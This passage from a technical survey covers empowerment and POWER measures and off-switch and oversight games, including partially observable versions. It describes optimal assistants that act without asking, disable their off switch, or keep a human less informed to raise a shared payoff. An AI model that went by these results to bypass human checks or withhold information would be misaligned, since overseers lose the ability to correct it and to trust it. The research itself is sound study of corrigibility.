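Each term measures how much we learn about the new reading from the actions so far, given the earlier readings. For an agent that enters the room and gets a hint with q = 3/4, the first term is 0 because its actions don't affect the hint. The second is 0.19 because its choice of door then affects the outcome.

### Noise, blurred sensors and other agents

In a continuous world without noise, an agent could produce infinitely many distinct results by slightly varying how far it moves its arm. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the movement, which they say can represent limited precision in the agent's actions or sensors.

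Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, treat the two kinds of noise separately. They study linear systems, in which effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes. The state x and the sensor output y follow

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gη

y = Cx + Fν

Here u is the control signal, η is random disturbance in the world and ν is random error in the sensor. The matrix C determines which parts of the state the sensor picks up, and how strongly, so a system might report a cart's position but not its speed. Empowerment is the channel capacity from the control signal over a period of length T to the sensor output at the end of that period. The signal's total power is limited, because otherwise the agent could make the effect of any noise negligible.

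With a single state variable, the capacity in bits is

½ log₂( 1 + c²U / (c²W + N) )

where U is the variance that the control signal can produce in the state, W is the variance from disturbances, N is the variance of the sensor error and c is the sensor's sensitivity. Suppose U = 15, W = 1 and c = 1. With a perfect sensor (N = 0) the capacity is 2 bits, and with N = 4 it falls to 1 bit. Doubling the sensitivity to c = 2 raises it to about 1.5 bits, but no increase in sensitivity can take it above 2, because a more sensitive sensor also picks up more of the disturbance. If c = 0, the agent has no empowerment, however much it can move the state.

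Tiomkin and colleagues assume that the agent knows the starting state. Their model therefore covers blurred or incomplete measurement of the results, but not the two-door room, where the agent doesn't know what its actions will do. An agent with a correct model of the world but an uncertain starting state would have less empowerment than this formula gives.

In one example, the capacity levels off as the control signal gets longer, because the effects of early inputs fade. If a system loses half of any push every second, a push from ten seconds ago has less than a thousandth of its original effect. The system's dynamics can therefore set the time horizon for measuring empowerment, which a researcher normally has to choose.

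Other agents can reduce empowerment in the same way as noise. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) give each agent its own sensor matrix C, which selects the parts of its future state that it tries to control. The noise term then includes the effects of other agents' actions on those parts. In the example above, a perfect sensor and another agent that adds a variance of 4 would again leave 1 bit. The agents adjust their signals to one another until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own. Interference lowers an agent's empowerment only if it affects the parts of the state that the agent's sensor matrix selects.

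Shah and colleagues tested two systems. Two pendulums joined by a tendon cooperated when they had similar strength, but when their strengths were unequal, one came to dominate the other. A flock of 125 agents, each maximising its own empowerment, split into two bands moving in opposite directions. In earlier work, agents that each maximised the number of different views they could reach had formed flocks that stayed together and moved the same way. Shah and colleagues say that the precise choice of sensors matters. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the earlier agents also had a different objective and a small set of discrete actions.

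### Control over one's own sensors

An agent can change its sensor readings without changing anything else. In the earlier example of the coin under a cup, let S be the agent's camera view. If the agent leaves the cup alone, it sees a cup, and if it lifts the cup, it sees heads or tails. The view always shows which action it took, so the choice gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment, even though it can't turn the coin over. Giving each belief its own reward distorted POWER in the same way.

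Csaky separates the two kinds of influence. He describes an agent as connected to the world by "bridges", such as cameras, grippers or permissions to use a tool. Part of each bridge belongs to the agent, such as where a camera points, and part belongs to the world, such as whether something blocks its view. He proves that if the sensor settings follow a fixed schedule and the world is deterministic, the agent's empowerment over its observations is at most its empowerment over states, because each final state produces only one observation. If the agent can adjust its sensors as it likes, the bound may fail, as it does with the coin.

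To exclude this kind of credit, Csaky counts only influence that reaches the sensors by changing the state of the world. This would remove the bit for turning a camera, but not the bits for operating a display. An agent with a remote control and a television with 1,000 channels still has about 10 bits, because the television is part of the world. That agent scores higher than one standing in a room with two marked doors.

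An agent still needs some control over what it can observe. Csaky uses "interface empowerment" for control over the conditions that determine what a sensor can pick up. Suppose the labels in the two-door room are readable only with the lamp on, and the lamp is off. An agent that can't turn on the lamp will never learn which door is which. If it can, it has 1 bit of interface empowerment, and turning on the lamp raises the empowerment of the doors from 0 to 1 bit. Csaky proves that an agent must have some interface empowerment if it can remove its uncertainty only by reaching certain viewing conditions and these don't come about by themselves.

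Gathering information and exerting influence can also compete. If an agent interacts with its world only through an interface that carries at most b bits, the influence of its actions on its observations and the influence of its observations on its later actions add up to at most b bits. With a limit of 100 bits, an agent that uses 70 to steer a conversation can take in and act on at most 30. This limit applies to the information that actually flows, whereas empowerment measures the most that could flow from actions to observations.

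Csaky also tested what happens when an agent maximises empowerment without regard to relevance. The agent has to find out four hidden bits, and can also set an unrelated eight-bit display. The agent that maximised empowerment set the display and learned nothing, so it guessed the hidden bits correctly one time in 16. Csaky's own method, which counts control over something only if changing it would help reveal the hidden facts or would affect the task, succeeded every time. He designed the example to make empowerment fail, so it shows that this failure is possible but not how often it would happen. His method also requires someone to specify which hidden facts matter, whereas empowerment was attractive partly because it needed no such choice.

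### A person's goals and an assistant that tries to empower them

Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal state that offers little empowerment. The same problem arises if an assistant tries to maximise a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare three measures of what a person can do in a given state:

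- Individual power depends on how likely the person would be to achieve each goal on a list, if they pursued it. It is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of these probabilities, after raising each to a power of at least 1.
- Goal revelation is the number of bits that an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens.
- Empowerment is the closed-loop version, applied to the whole sequence of states and not only the last one.

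They prove that a quantity B, which rises with individual power, is at most the goal revelation, which in turn is at most the empowerment. The first inequality assumes that no course of events can achieve two of the goals, and that the observer initially considers the goals equally likely. If people usually achieve their goals, an observer who guesses that whatever happened is what the person wanted will usually be right. Watching must therefore provide some information about the goal, and Fano's inequality gives the minimum in bits. The second inequality holds because a goal can affect events only through the person's actions, so events can't reveal more about it than the actions can transmit.

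Neither inequality holds in reverse. In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act in. A robot can either let the person pursue the goals, or block the goals and let the person flip seven irrelevant switches. With the switches, the person has eight choices at each step (flip one, or none), which gives 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. With the goals, there are only 13 possible outcomes, since the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or reach none, which gives 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the person reaches none of their goals.

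Maximising goal revelation can also fail. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a device that delivers the right one 90% of the time. If someone rewires the device to deliver the other one, events still reveal 0.9 bits about the person's goal, but the person never achieves it. Only B falls, from 0.53 bits to 0, because it depends on achieving goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 simple environments with 50 states each. The average state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a B of 0.274 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 58% of environments, and goal revelation and B in 42%. Chance alone would give about 2%, so the measures are clearly related, but not closely enough to replace one another. The simulation's design also made agreement more likely, because every outcome was one of the person's possible goals,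 so there were no irrelevant switches.

A further result can be used to monitor people who use a deployed system, even when their possible goals overlap. It requires the share of sessions in which people achieve their goal and the average number of goals a session satisfies, intended or not. Suppose there are ten possible goals, people achieve theirs 80% of the time, and a session satisfies two goals on average. A session would then satisfy a randomly chosen goal 20% of the time, and the formula guarantees at least 1.2 bits of goal revelation, out of a possible 3.3. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that training a system on this number would corrupt the measurement.

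All of these results assume that the person, the robot and the observer see the full state. Suppose the doors in the two-door room have no labels, and a person wants either B or C. The person has 1 bit of empowerment at the true state, but they get what they want only half the time. If the calculation lets the person's choices depend only on what they can see, their individual power is log₂(½ + ½) = 0. Labelling the doors raises individual power to 1 but leaves empowerment at the true state unchanged. A robot that maximised empowerment at the true state would therefore have no reason to label the doors, even without irrelevant switches or rewiring. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that partial observability would change both how to calculate the chance of achieving a goal and how an observer infers the goal from events.

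### Estimates for language-model agents

Calculating empowerment exactly requires the probability of every reading after every action, which nobody has for a language model that browses the web. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed EELMA, an algorithm that approximates empowerment from the text of multi-turn interactions. They applied it to text-based games and to realistic tasks that involve using websites and tools. Empowerment correlated strongly with the agents' average performance on the tasks, and states and actions with high empowerment were often turning points. They propose using empowerment, which doesn't require specifying a goal, to supplement tests of task success.

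Estimating empowerment from records of interactions partly avoids crediting an agent for things it doesn't know how to do. An agent that never finds out how to open the safe leaves no record of opening it, so it would probably get little credit for being able to. The estimate also covers only what appears in the text of the records. If an agent deletes a file and no later message mentions it, the deletion doesn't count toward the agent's estimated empowerment.

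The correlation with performance is encouraging, but it may depend on the environments. In games and web tasks that people design, most of what an agent can change relates to the task. In an environment with many settings that don't affect the task, like the switches, an agent could have high empowerment and accomplish little.

### POWER against empowerment

If an agent can choose with certainty among k final outcomes, its POWER with independent uniform rewards is k/(k + 1) and its empowerment is log₂ k. Both increase with k, so they rank such positions in the same order. The two rankings can differ when the route matters or when outcomes are random.

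Turner and colleagues argue in an appendix to the 2021 paper that empowerment misjudges control in some cases. One objection is that it requires an arbitrary number of steps n, and in some worlds it never settles as n grows. Suppose an agent in a hall must enter one of two side rooms, then return to the hall, and so on. After an odd number of steps it can be in either room, which gives 1 bit, and after an even number it is always in the hall, which gives 0. POWER does settle as the agent becomes more patient. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a very patient agent in the hall has a POWER of 7/12, the average of the expected rewards for the hall (1/2) and the better room (2/3).

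Two positions can also have equal empowerment for every n even though one offers more control over the path. Suppose an agent passes through one of two middle states and then ends in one of two final states. In one version, the choice of middle state determines the final state. In the other, the agent can choose each separately. Empowerment is 1 bit over one step and over two steps in both versions. With uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, the agent's POWER is about 0.62 in the first version and 0.67 in the second, because only the second always lets it pick both the better middle state and the better final state.

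A defender of empowerment can reply that S should be the whole sequence of states. The agent with linked choices then has 1 bit, the one with separate choices has 2, and the agent in the hall gains 1 bit every two steps. Turner and colleagues suggest this kind of repair but consider POWER better suited to MDPs because it is defined using optimal value. The closed-loop measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use also takes the whole sequence. The researcher still has to choose a time limit or report a rate, since the total can grow indefinitely. The levelling-off that Tiomkin and colleagues found helps only in systems where the influence of the past fades.

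Empowerment and POWER can also disagree when outcomes are random, and changing S to the whole sequence doesn't fix this. Suppose a music player has two buttons, each of which plays a random song from its own list of 100, and the lists share no songs. The song always reveals which button the listener pressed, so the listener has 1 bit of empowerment. If the listener's liking for each song is independent and uniform, the average liking is almost the same for both lists, so the listener's POWER is only about 0.516. The two-door room with a hint of accuracy 0.85 has less empowerment, 0.39 bits, but more POWER, 0.617.

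Empowerment measures how reliably an agent can produce a distinguishable difference, while POWER measures how much that difference is worth to the agent. POWER therefore also depends on the tastes we assume the agent has. If one button plays a list of jazz and the other a list of opera, a listener who likes only one of them may care a great deal which button they press. A distribution over goals that reflected this would raise the POWER of the choice, but its empowerment would still be 1 bit.

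## An AI and a human who see different things: the partially observable off-switch game

POWER and empowerment measure the position of a single agent, but an off switch involves both a machine that might disable it and a human who might press it. An agent that expects a positive reward from carrying on will resist shutdown, but only if it treats its goal as settled. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that wants whatever a particular human wants and isn't sure what that is.

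### The original game

The human gets utility U if the robot takes a particular action and 0 if it doesn't. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can take the action immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. It aims to maximise her utility.

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting always gives the larger of U and 0. Acting gives U and switching off gives 0, so neither can beat waiting, whatever the robot believes. The advantage of waiting over the better of the two is

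Δ = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 )

Suppose a household robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its owner would gain 10 if it threw out some old boxes, and a 10% chance that she would lose 20. Throwing them out is worth 7 on average and asking first is worth 9, so Δ is 2. Her answer is free information, which never lowers the value of a decision.

This works only because her answer depends on U. A power cut that stops the robot at random gives it no information about the boxes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 9 − 11ε, and the robot does better by acting once ε is above 2/11, or about 18%. A robot that is certain about U has nothing to learn from her, so it will bypass her if there is any chance she is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

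In this game the human knows everything the robot knows, plus her own preferences, but a real assistant may have read code that its user hasn't.

### Private observations on both sides

Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. Chance picks a state from a distribution that both players know, and each player gets a private observation that depends on the state. The assistant then acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the human allows the action or stops it. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action happened. Each player's plan can use only that player's observation. A pair of plans is optimal if it has the highest expected payoff.

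In their File Deletion game, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, which is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoff is 0 if the code doesn't run, and otherwise it is as follows:

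| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing from the request. On version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so she stops it. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The code runs only in the two cases on the bottom row, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

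Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code contributes 3 − 1 = 2. Modern code contributes 5, because the human, when asked, stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (2 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

The assistant has nine possible plans. The table gives the expected payoff of each when the human responds as well as she can.

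| | Runs modern code | Asks about modern code | Switches off on modern code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs legacy code | 1/2 | 7/4 | 1/2 |
| Asks about legacy code | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Switches off on legacy code | 0 | 5/4 | 0 |

The unique best plan bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. The human does the same thing in both plans, and the whole gain over always asking comes from legacy code on version 1.0. If the assistant always asks, she stops that code because it might be modern code that would crash her computer, although the assistant knows that it isn't. Players who could see everything would get a payoff of 2, because they would also avoid running legacy code on version 2.0.

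### When one side knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues call a player's observation redundant if it gives no information about the state beyond what the other player's observation gives. If the assistant's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair of plans in which the assistant always waits. If the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits.

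Suppose the human reads a thermometer and the assistant gets a noisy copy of her reading. Giving the assistant her exact reading could not lower the pair's best payoff. She would then know everything the assistant knew, so the pair would lose nothing if the assistant always left the decision to her. That plan ignores the assistant's reading, so it gives the same payoff with the noisy copy and is optimal there too. This holds even if she doesn't see the full state. The original off-switch game is a special case, in which the robot has no private information and the human knows her own preferences.

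The same reasoning applies to messages. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always wait without loss. In the File Deletion game, it would only need to say whether the code is legacy or modern, and the payoff would rise to 2. If instead the human can tell the assistant everything she has observed, which here is her version number, the payoff is also 2, but the assistant never has to wait. Full communication in either direction gives the same payoff, so a designer can't choose between the two on payoff alone.

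### A better-informed human can get fewer requests

The assistant should not always defer more when the human knows more or when the assistant knows less, although these two extremes suggest that it should. Garber and colleagues give counterexamples for both cases.

For the human's half, suppose there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, and only the assistant can tell the types of code apart.

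| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of the version number, so she can't distinguish 1.0 from 1.1. On version 2.0 she always allows the code. If she sees a 1, she expects (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −3/4 from running it, so she stops it. Given her plan, the assistant compares its own moves:

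- With type A, asking contributes 3 and running the code contributes 1 − 2 + 3 = 2.
- With type B, asking contributes 3 and running the code contributes −5 + 3 + 3 = 1.

It should therefore ask in both cases, and the expected payoff is 6/6 = 1. (The appendix lists 2/3 for this case, but the payoff table gives 1.) Allowing everything would give an expected payoff of only 1/2.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. She still allows the code on version 2.0, and there are four ways to treat the other two versions.

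| Human allows | Assistant's best plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1.0 and 1.1 | Ask about both types | 1/2 |
| Only 1.0 | Ask about A, run B | 5/6 |
| Only 1.1 | Run A, ask about B | 4/3 |
| Neither | Ask about both types | 1 |

Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B, which the human stops on version 1.0 and allows on version 1.1. She therefore gets half as many requests as before, although she now knows more.

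The human's knowledge of the version is most useful for type B code, where the right decision differs between versions 1.0 and 1.1 and a mistake can lose 5. But she can't see the type, so she has to follow one rule whenever the assistant asks. The rule that suits type B is wrong for type A, since it blocks a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allows a loss of 2 on version 1.1. Running type A code without asking recovers the gain of 1. The reversal doesn't require the human to infer anything from a request, because she would make the same choices if she ignored the fact that the assistant had asked.

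### A less informed assistant

In another of the paper's examples, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code but may introduce new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees whether there are few, some or many bugs. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
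| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that sees all three levels asks unless there are many bugs, when the fix helps everyone. When asked, novices accept and experts decline, so the expected payoff is 11/6, the highest possible. If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many", it has to treat them alike. Fixing the bugs without asking contributes 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 across those two levels. Asking contributes 7, as long as experts still decline to avoid losing 4 if there are only a few bugs. The assistant therefore asks only when there are few bugs, which is one third of cases instead of two thirds, and the expected payoff drops to 5/3.

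### Limited messages

Messages can have the same effect. In the next example, the assistant sees A₁, A₂ or A₃, and the human sees one of four equally likely observations, B₁ to B₄. A₁ and A₂ each have a probability of 1%. Each entry is the payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of its column, so the expected payoff is the sum of the entries where the action happens, divided by four.

| | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
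|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B₂ | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B₃ | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| B₄ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant can't send messages, it should always wait. The human then allows the action only at B₄, which gives 30/4. Acting unasked at A₃ would give 29.5/4.

If the assistant can send one of two messages before the human decides, the best plan is to wait at A₁ and A₂, tell her which of the two it saw, and act without asking at A₃. This plan gives (15 + 15 + 9.5)/4, or about 9.9, and the assistant now waits in only 2% of cases. With three messages, it can tell her everything it saw and go back to always waiting.

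Garber and colleagues have 1 where this table has 1.5. With their number, the two-message case is a tie, because the assistant does equally well by always waiting and sending the same message for A₂ and A₃. Their list of possibilities omits this plan. Changing the 1 to 1.5 breaks the tie, so their conclusion holds.

They also show that the assistant may wait less when the human can no longer send messages. In their example, it waits in 40% of cases if she can send it one bit, and in 20% if she can't. Without messages, it switches itself off in the other 80%, so an assistant that defers less doesn't always take over.

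### More information still never lowers the payoff

In all of these examples, extra information or an extra message raised the expected payoff, whether the assistant deferred more or less. Garber and colleagues apply a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya to show that, in every game of this kind, the best expected payoff is at least as high with a more informative pair of observations. Here, one pair is less informative than another if it is the other pair with separate noise added to each player's observation. The noise can't depend on what the other player saw, because it could then pass that information across.

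The theorem implies nothing about deference because the players choose only the states in which the action happens. New information lets them choose from new sets of states, and the best of those may require more or fewer requests.

It also assumes that the human takes the assistant's plan into account. If she ignores that it asked and relies only on her own observation, she can do worse by knowing more. In one of the paper's games, the payoffs for two types of code are +1 and +1 in situation 1, +2 and −3 in situation 2, and −4 and −4 in situation 3. If she can recognise each situation, she allows the code only in situation 1, because it loses 1/2 on average in situation 2, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If she can recognise only situation 3, she allows the code in the other two. The assistant then asks about the first type and switches itself off for the second, and the expected payoff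 is 1/2. An assistant that wanted only the best for her would therefore have a reason to keep her less informed.

### Is this power-seeking?

In the File Deletion game, the assistant bypasses the human because it has useful private information and shares her payoff. The permutation theorems give a different reason, that most goals favour keeping control, but that reason does not apply here. If we reverse the sign of every payoff in the table, the assistant's best plan is to switch off when it sees legacy code and ask the human when it sees modern code.

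The same trick works for every game of this kind in which not acting is worth 0. If we take an optimal pair of plans and swap "act" with "switch off" in the assistant's plan and "allow" with "stop" in the human's, the action happens in exactly the states where it didn't before. The new plans are optimal when the sign of every payoff is reversed. So for each payoff function under which an optimal assistant acts without asking, there is another under which it shuts itself down without asking. There is no majority of goals that favor control, because a running assistant has no further choices to make in this game. If it did, the permutation arguments might apply again.

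Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that bypasses a human to maximise her own payoff is still a concern, because the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. For example, she may dislike it when an assistant runs code without asking her. If each such case lowers her payoff by more than 1, the best plan in the File Deletion game is to switch off on legacy code and ask about modern code, for a payoff of 5/4. Always asking is never the best plan, however much she minds. In practice, a human who sees only that the assistant disabled its switch also can't tell whether it used private information on her behalf or had a different goal.

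### Relaxing the assumptions

The game has one round, a rational human, no penalty for asking for feedback, and a payoff that both sides share exactly. The assumption about feedback matters even in the original game, where the household robot gains 2 by asking and so stops asking once the penalty for a question exceeds 2.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a game with many rounds, a cost for asking, and payoffs that may differ between the players, neither of whom has private information. In each round, an AI system acts or asks while a human decides whether to trust it or oversee it, and she can't override it unless it asks. Overman and Bayati assume that asking is a burden and that a single shared function tracks how each player's value changes when that player alone changes its plan. Under these conditions, if the AI system gains by acting on its own more often,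 the human doesn't lose. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as a specification for designers to meet.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a game in which the AI and the human each have private information and asking the human lowers the payoff. In one example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is about to give way, so the expected payoff is −840. The operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard and expects +430 otherwise, which averages to +49, so she would let the robot go ahead. Asking lowers the payoff by 100. If she doesn't treat a request as evidence of danger, asking wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the stack falls.

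If both understood that the robot asks only when it knows of a hazard, she would stop it whenever it asked. The robot doesn't know whether she minds accidents this much, but it should ask if it thinks the chance that she does is above 100/840, or about 12%. At a chance of 50%, this understanding is worth 96 per round on average. The request itself conveys that there is a hazard, so it works like the two messages in the earlier example.

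This failure depends on Tong's robot being able only to act or ask, a restriction Garber's assistant doesn't have. If the robot could also switch itself off without penalty, it would, unless an operator who doesn't mind accidents would gain more than 840 from the grab.

The failure also shrinks when the game repeats. With Tong's numbers, the operator starts to oversee once she puts the probability of a hazard above 34%. Any outcome of the hazardous grab raises her estimate from 30% to at least 46%, so one accident is enough to make her oversee. The robot can also ask in a round when it expects her to ignore the request, so that she oversees it in later rounds. Tong hasn't worked out the best combination of the two.

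Most work on imperfect humans leaves the human fully informed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) allows for arbitrary beliefs and other kinds of irrationality. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), the human is rational only with some probability, so the agent must weigh its belief against her reliability. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, and if she isn't, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds shutdown instructions that the robot can block or trigger, and allows the human to have no ranking between some outcomes.

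Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that uncertainty about the human's goal might not lead an AI agent to defer, because the agent might not value learning or might not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* adds a condition for deference, which it credits to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that the agent must have no other source of the information it would get from the human. If the household robot could disable its switch and then find out whether the boxes matter, it would get 9, which is as much as it would get by deferring to a perfect owner and more than by deferring to one who sometimes gets it wrong.

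One open problem Tong lists is a version of the game in which the world has a lasting state and only the AI system knows how actions change it. Nayebi's multi-round guarantees in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* come from the weights on the agent's safety utilities, so they don't show what the agent would do with a shared payoff alone.
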